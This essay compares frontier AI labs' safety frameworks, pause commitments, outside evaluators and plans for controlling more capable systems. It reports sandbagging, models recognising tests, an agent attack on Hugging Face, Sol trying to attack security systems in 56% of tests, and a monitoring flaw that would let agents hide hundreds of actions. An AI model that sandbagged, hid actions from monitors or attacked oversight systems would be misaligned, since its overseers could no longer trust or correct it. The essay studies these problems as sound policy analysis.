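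Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards already have a different kind of trigger. Since August, OpenAI has applied extra monitoring to any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Staff can apply this rule without first showing that the model could cause a particular disaster. The drawback is that Sol's capability level is an arbitrary place to start monitoring. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for regulators, states that it is triggered by legal thresholds for computing power, whereas the Preparedness Framework is not.

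The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so in cybersecurity a model far more capable than Astra would cross no new threshold. The European code of practice, as METR quotes it, guards against this by requiring each risk to have at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

### One model under three frameworks

In a hypothetical trial, a developer tests whether its new model could help a novice make a known biological agent. It recruits people who have a biology degree but no experience with dangerous pathogens. Half of them use the model and half use a search engine. OpenAI's tests divide making a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In the hypothetical trial, the volunteers with the model do far better on the first three stages, but nobody in either group produces a workable plan for the last two.

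In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The volunteers count as novices, because the framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It is less clear whether the model *enables* them, because it has brought them closer to a weapon but they would still need other help. The committee could find that the model is High or that it isn't, or order further study.

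If OpenAI chose High, it would need security controls that meet its High standard, and misuse safeguards that meet the same standard before giving outsiders access. It could keep training the model and using it internally. The Critical level for biology would not apply, because that level covers models that help experts develop a novel threat, or that can complete the whole process without human help when connected to equipment.

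OpenAI measures a model's assistance against the tools available in 2021. A control group using a modern search engine may get answers written by AI, which would make the group stronger than the framework intends and the new model's contribution look smaller. Google DeepMind's baseline also excludes generative AI.

Google DeepMind asks a different question. Its first level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain reference scenarios, to produce additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The attack would plainly be severe, but the additional expected harm is ten deaths a year:

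(2/10,000 − 1/10,000) × 100,000 = 10.

The phrase could refer to the size of the attack or the size of the expected increase, and the answer depends on which is meant. Either way, the trial can't settle the question by itself, because it measures what volunteers can plan, not how many people would try. If Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the level, the framework would call for protecting the weights and safeguarding deployment.

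Microsoft's classification would depend heavily on the volunteers' level of skill. A model is High if it meaningfully helps a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science or engineering education, to develop and deliver a known weapon. It is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The biology graduates look medium-skilled, so the model would be High, but the same help given to people with no scientific training would make it Critical. However, High requires help with delivery as well as development, and these volunteers got stuck before delivery, so the model might not reach High at all. Medium doesn't fit well either, because it concerns help for experts with a doctorate.

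OpenAI cautiously treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The committee should therefore probably classify the hypothetical model as High without waiting for volunteers to finish all five stages. But the definition of High doesn't require this, and two committees could apply it in good faith to the same results and disagree.

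### When the tests can't say whether a model has crossed

These disagreements arise even when test results are clear, and the results are often unclear. One common problem is saturation, where models score so highly on a test that the test can no longer distinguish between them. When OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that test material had appeared in the training data, which could have inflated the score.

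OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became known more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on it, and also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and separately gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are more persuasive than the perfect score, but such testing is slow and specialised, and the new test will become less useful as its 20 vulnerabilities age.

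Tests can also understate a model's ability. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around it. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools and settings. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may train the model further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker could.

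A safeguard that starts only once a company recognises that a model is dangerous can also stay off because the company underestimates the model. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that breached Hugging Face, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

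A harder problem is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework says a company can respond by using a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. The second is sensible but difficult, because a company that can't get a model to show its abilities has little to base an upper bound on. Tests of how a model behaves have a similar problem. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built tests that gave models a chance to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the tests and held back would get the same result.

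Some thresholds are defined so that they can be confirmed only after the capability has taken effect. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement by causing a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, AI research would have been running at several times its old speed for months. OpenAI also gives an earlier indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this again raises the problem of deciding what counts as one.

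A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification, and OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI still acted on this assessment by pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework supports some caution of this kind, since it requires additional safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical. But it gives the committee no category for a model whose level remains unknown.

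The missing category matters because it determines the burden of proof. If a company acts only once it has shown that a model is dangerous, weak tests let dangerous models through. The alternative is to act whenever the company can't show that a model is safe, but then weak tests hold back harmless models, and a saturated test can't clear any model. This more cautious rule seems better for the highest thresholds, where a mistake could kill thousands of people and waiting usually just delays a release. It would also give companies a commercial reason to build harder tests, because they would need a good test to clear a model for release.

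### Descriptions or numbers

Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds suit an immature science, and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench gives that argument some support. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, it would have had to decide whether a possibly contaminated score of 100% counted. Because OpenAI had described the danger in words, it could discard the doubtful test, build another and keep the threshold. A description of what an attacker could do will probably remain useful longer than any particular set of questions.

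A threshold described in words leaves a company room to decide that an inconvenient result falls just short. A numerical threshold leaves less room, because once the company has published a benchmark and a pass mark, an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test and check the result. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of their peers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

But a precise score can measure the wrong thing. A model could stay below a limit on a benchmark of written questions about pathogens and still give excellent guidance on practical laboratory work. A developer could also train a model to do well on the benchmark without making it safer in any other way. xAI's number is meaningful only if someone has shown how the score relates to the danger, which is the hard step in the earlier calculation. xAI's framework also describes its thresholds and procedures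 as ones the company "may utilize", so the company is free not to use them.

The two approaches can work together. The European code requires "measurable" levels, and a company could meet this requirement with a description of the danger backed by several tests. OpenAI's framework already has that structure, because each automated test has a score that indicates a possible crossing. OpenAI could publish those scores and promise to treat any model that reaches one as having crossed the threshold, unless it can publicly explain why the model has not. Outsiders could then hold the company to the threshold, and its experts could still reject a bad test.

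In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a broader kind of threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would agree on successive limits to general capability and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This would give companies a common scale without requiring anyone to write test questions about weapons. But perplexity is a poor measure of any particular danger. If two models predicted text equally well but only one had received extra training in hacking, only that one might be able to break into a power company.

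## Promises to stop, and who can order a stop

A pause commitment is a company's promise to wait, rather than carry on, if a model crosses a threshold before the required safeguards are ready. A complete commitment has four parts: the condition that starts the pause, its scope, its duration, and the condition for resuming work.

The scope of a pause largely determines what a company gives up and what the pause prevents. A company that delays a release loses sales, but it can keep training and so keep up with its rivals. If it stops training, it gives up that progress too. But a pause on releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

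METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks found that nine include conditions for halting release and eight include conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's framework includes neither.

| Company | What starts the pause | What stops | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A model needs the third level of safeguards, and Anthropic can't provide them or an equivalent | Use of the released model, and training of models at least as capable | The safeguards are in place |
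| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | The company doesn't judge the risk acceptable | By implication, development or release | The company judges the risk acceptable |
| Meta (since replaced) | High: significant help towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: the model would "uniquely" enable one | High: release. Critical: development | Critical: Meta has identified adequate safeguards |
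| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce | Development and release | Methods for reducing the risk have caught up |
| G42 | G42 can't reach the required level of safeguards | Unrestricted release, or development if security falls short | Not stated |
| Amazon | A model crosses a threshold and safeguards don't reduce the risk enough | Release | Amazon has added adequate safeguards |
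| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry queries, or is dishonest at least half the time on a benchmark | Release | Results below those limits |
| Naver | Safeguards haven't proven effective | Release | They have |
| Magic | A model passes a benchmark score before Magic has tests for dangerous abilities | Development | The tests are ready |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Not stated |

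None of these clauses sets a duration, so a pause would last until the company decided it had met its own condition for resuming. OpenAI's clause requires it only to specify good enough safeguards before resuming, although a separate rule requires it to have safeguards during development. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to stop. It gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, and readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop.

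xAI's limits are the easiest to check, but one of them is very lenient. A model could be dishonest in 49% of cases on MASK, the benchmark xAI uses for honesty, and still qualify for release.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed the third level of security, and that security wasn't ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Version 3.1 followed in April with a clarification, which Anthropic (2026) summarised as "we remain free to take measures such as pausing".

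Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old promise to stop always had exceptions. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund add that many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

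Before Version 3.0, Anthropic planned strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had, so the change mainly affects future models. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now a recommendation to the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

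Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force very costly safeguards or a pause.

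Events just before the change partly support this second reason. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had, and that the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research. The old threshold may have been a poor trigger, but a critic could reasonably say that Anthropic removed it just as its models were about to cross it.

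Williams and Freund disliked the update at first and became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options when it couldn't meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They prefer the third, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they accept that a company that broke an explicit promise would have faced far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high.

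### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies also tie their conduct to that of rivals. OpenAI does so in its rule on lowering safeguards, and Meta did so with the word "uniquely" in its old threshold. According to the version 3.0 text that METR quotes, Google DeepMind may consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches the protection of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". This test is looser than OpenAI's rule, which at least requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind could pass its test with bad security if the whole industry protects its weights badly.

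In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

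The charge of moving the goalposts is well supported for Anthropic, whose old and new wording anyone can compare. Russell's description goes further than Anthropic's text, because the company still commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do and remains free to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views are a reason to check the reviewers' wording against the policies, but they don't make the comparison wrong.

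### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one company pauses, others take the lead.
2. Those others are less careful.
3. So a pause by one company raises the total risk.

Whether a company loses its lead by pausing depends on how long it pauses and how far ahead it is. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 and was still preparing to release the model in September. A pause until Anthropic could keep out the best-equipped state attackers might last for years, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, claims that such security isn't currently possible, according to Williams and Freund. But losing the lead may matter less than Anthropic suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible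 and others copy them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei admits a company can do this from second place.

The premise that rivals are less careful is convenient for any company. Each can say it about the others, but they can't all be right. Whether it is true depends largely on which rival would take the lead. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first, only slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave xAI a failing grade. For Anthropic, the premise is therefore fairly plausible if xAI would take the lead, and much less so if OpenAI would.

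The two premises aren't enough to support the conclusion, because even a careful company adds risk by continuing. Its models can cause accidents, and competition from it gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The risk when everybody races could easily be higher than the risk when only the less careful companies do. A pause might also persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But outsiders might dismiss a pause as a false alarm, because a company that can't show its model is safe may be equally unable to show that it is dangerous.

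Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against pausing *alone*. A company could accept it and still promise to pause whenever its main rivals do.

### When a conditional promise holds

An example with invented numbers shows when such a promise would work. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause. Business is worth 10 points to each company if neither gets ahead. If only one continues, it gains an extra 6 points and the company that pauses loses 12. Each company would lose 200 points in a disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening if both pause, 6% if only one continues and 10% if both continue.

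Each company's expected payoff is the value of its business minus 200 times the chance of disaster. For example, if both pause, each gets 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | −14, 4 |
| A continues | 4, −14 | −10, −10 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, because 8 is more than 4. If B continues, A does better by continuing, because −10 is better than −14. A promise to pause if the other company does is therefore stable, since neither company gains by breaking it once both have paused. But A must be fairly confident in B before it starts. If *p* is the probability that B pauses, pausing is better for A when

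8*p* − 14(1 − *p*) > 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.5.

The promise fails if getting ahead is valuable enough. A company that continues while the other pauses raises the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which lowers its own expected payoff by 10 points. If the prize for getting ahead rises from 6 points to 12, it exceeds that loss, and continuing alone is worth 10 points, compared with 8 for a joint pause. Both companies then continue and get −10 each, although both would prefer the joint pause.

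The promise also fails if one company doubts the danger. Suppose the prize is 6 again, but B thinks each chance of disaster is half as large. B then values continuing alone at 10 and a joint pause at 9, so it continues. A expects this and continues too.

Inspection can give both companies reason to keep the promise even when the prize is 12. Suppose B secretly continues, and A finds out with probability *q* and immediately resumes, leaving both companies at −10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 20*q* to B on average. If *q* is above 0.1, that is less than the 8 points B gets from a joint pause. The real threshold would probably be higher, because B would keep whatever progress it made before A found out.

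In this example, a lone pause reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 6%, so A's reason for refusing to pause alone is commercial. Anthropic's argument holds only if B racing alone is more dangerous than both companies racing. If the chance of disaster with only B racing were 12%, A would have to be 80% confident in B before pausing. But if B accepted the 12% figure, it would also have a stronger reason to keep a joint pause, because continuing alone would be worth −8 to it. So the premises that justify refusing to pause alone also strengthen the case for pausing together, provided the less careful company believes them.

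### Who can order a stop

A promise to pause also depends on who inside the company can enforce it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a stop. In the text METR quotes, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power to override the group. The present arrangement does make one person clearly accountable, but that person also answers for the company's revenue.

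The group also needs staff to run tests and write reports for it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team. Other staff may take over the team's work. If nobody does, the group would keep its formal role but have much less evidence for its recommendations.

Anthropic spreads authority more widely. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. Version 2.2 of the policy let the officer and the chief executive together approve temporary substitutes for missing safeguards.

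Version 3.0 gave Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, a role in one important case. According to Williams and Freund, both must approve the risk report if the company wants to proceed partly because a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already create. This puts a check on the argument that a company is most likely to misuse, and presumably either body could block the model by withholding approval. But Anthropic doesn't need their approval if it simply judges the risk to be low.

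The trust gained further powers in April 2026. Under version 3.2, it can request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers help the trust find out when something is wrong, but none of them lets it stop training.

The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives. It recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and state clearly who decides. Google DeepMind may have an effective private procedure, but outsiders can't count on a stop if they don't know who could order it.

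### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work can keep up. He became convinced of this after AI began to advance much faster that summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports his estimate that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic.

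He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, to check whether the companies follow their safety measures. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption from the US government. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

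Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Infobae correctly objects that letting others watch the company is not the same as slowing down. But the payoff example suggests that access could still matter, because companies can keep a conditional promise only if each can find out whether the others have stopped. Evaluators with access to every major developer could tell them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he named no specific policy.

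OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring of AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. The review shows that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but also how much the company can control what the public learns. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions independently.

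METR's later agreement with Anthropic is much stronger. In October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

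Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was more questionable because Anthropic will pay it directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this choice with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even with full access, an evaluator that could lose a valuable commercial partner has a reason to soften its findings.

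Employees must also feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from staff, whatever their contracts allow.

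On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the access that Altman promised. The criticism seems fair, because OpenAI decides what each evaluator can see based on what a particular assessment needs, while an employee can come across problems nobody planned to look for.

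In November METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

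Cotra's reading is open to dispute because version 3.0 defines the threshold relative to progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's estimate uses a later baseline. Even if Anthropic agreed with her, version 3.0 wouldn't require a pause. At that threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its own list. METR can report publicly that a company has crossed a threshold, but it has no power to make the company stop.

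In June, Amodei called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He returned to legislation in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

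## Plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people

A pause gives a company time to make its next model safe, but the company still needs to know how. Making a model safe is hardest when it outperforms the people who built it. Researchers use the term "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for what will follow if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast, MyJoyOnline reported.

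A plan for systems more capable than people has to cover both alignment and control. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Control means that people can still check, correct and stop the model, even if alignment fails.

### Why limits on misuse don't provide control

Frameworks mostly limit misuse. Their safeguards restrict who gets access to a model and what it will help with, on the assumption that the danger comes from a person who wants to use it as a tool. Companies can measure their progress on this. In 2026, for example, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while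 the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

That is good evidence that Anthropic can find holes in its misuse safeguards quickly, but not that a future model would follow Anthropic's instructions. In a control problem, the model itself may be the adversary. Restricting customers' access doesn't help, because the model is already inside the company. Staff may even use the model to write the software that monitors it.

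People may also be unable to judge the model's work. *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an early statement of the company's thinking, compares them to a chess novice struggling to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Capability tests can also lead people to misjudge a model, since a model that recognises a test can deliberately perform below its ability.

Protecting a model's weights from thieves also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's governance framework for regulators covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight. But the company's main framework still has no threshold for sabotage of safeguards, so OpenAI could follow that framework fully and have no agreed response to a model that attempts sabotage.

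Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in November that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If officials approved all of such a system's recommendations because they couldn't assess any of them, they would be in charge only in name.

### What the companies have published

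Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, using "amplified oversight" where people can't judge its work unaided. In one version, two copies of a model debate a question and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person decides which is right. The second assumes that the first has failed, so the developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

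The paper sets no dates, but it says AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and favours methods that developers can add to existing training. A developer can test the second line of defence by having a red team, playing the attacker, make a model behave as harmfully as possible. The defence has failed if the monitors miss the behaviour. A failure in the first line of defence is harder to recognise, because a person who can't judge an answer may not notice that a debate has led to the wrong one. The approach assumes that AI improves fairly smoothly as companies put in more computing power and research. If capabilities jumped suddenly, tests on one generation of models would be a poor guide to the next.

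Anthropic splits its plan into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals, and Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards. In the roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff or models. Its broadest security goal is due on 1 July 2027, which may be too late, since Anthropic thinks its systems could have those research abilities by early 2027.

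The roadmap currently has no alignment goal. The last one, archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was due on 1 October 2026. Under it, Anthropic would check a sample of its training data against its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It would also assess each major model's behaviour, partly with interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings), and test those assessments on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A senior official could approve temporary internal use of a new model before its audit was complete, and the goal's text said that he "usually will". This exception matters for control because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before the audit was finished.

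Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, after doing most of the work but testing its alignment arguments less than it had intended. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but Anthropic had designed the checks to find inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing new is weak evidence about problems Claude would overlook. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

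The Risk Reports come closer to providing a test of whether Anthropic's plan has failed. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* explains that each report describes what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what Anthropic does about it, with outside review under certain conditions. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". If a report could no longer support that conclusion, the plan would have failed. But the roadmap doesn't put a number on "very low" or promise to stop if the risk rises above it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds little in the roadmap likely to bind the company, and puts more weight on the Risk Reports and the need for senior approval of big advances.

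OpenAI has modeled its approach on the safety case, a structured argument that other safety-critical industries already use. Each case covers a system only in "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so a case for training a model in a sealed environment doesn't justify giving it access to a bank's computers.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed building safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Before a run, staff would clean up the training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. During the run, a monitoring system could alert someone on call and pause training automatically. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise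 tests, with limits that block further progress if exceeded. It admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star". The proposal doesn't cover internal or external deployment, although OpenAI later said it had introduced safety cases as part of a wider process.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that approval would come from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that staff would record dissenting views. He would add the board and some technical staff. He considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

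The clearest account of what failure would look like comes from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside evaluators. Apollo will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

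A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. The fourth is the most doubtful for future systems, because OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A safety case that depends on readable reasoning could therefore be sound for one model and fail for its successor.

The table applies the six tests of a concrete plan to the three companies' documents.

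| Test | Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Anthropic's roadmap and Risk Reports | OpenAI's safety-case proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None that binds the company | Calendar dates, and a forecast of automated research | A frontier reinforcement learning run |
| Action | Methods to develop and combine | Security, monitoring and policy work, with no current alignment goal | Document the safeguards, and pause the run if they fail |
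| Decision-maker | None | Senior leaders, with the board and trust in some cases | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Resources | No stated budget | Several projects finished or under way, no stated budget | Some practices in use, no stated budget |
| Date | None | December 2026 to July 2027 | None for the finished framework |
| Outside check | None | Review under some conditions, and METR's embedded staff | Four evaluators in a first round |

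None of the three passes every test. Anthropic does best on dates, and OpenAI does best on the trigger. Google DeepMind's paper does not commit the company to act on it, though it would be unfair to expect that of a research agenda.

OpenAI's November proposal for successive limits on general capability goes further in principle, because it would require developers to show that they could reliably monitor their models before passing the first limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores to start a common scale, but outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

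### Using AI to do alignment research

All three companies expect AI to help control AI. Google DeepMind would use AI for oversight. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but dissolved the team a year later. OpenAI now expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

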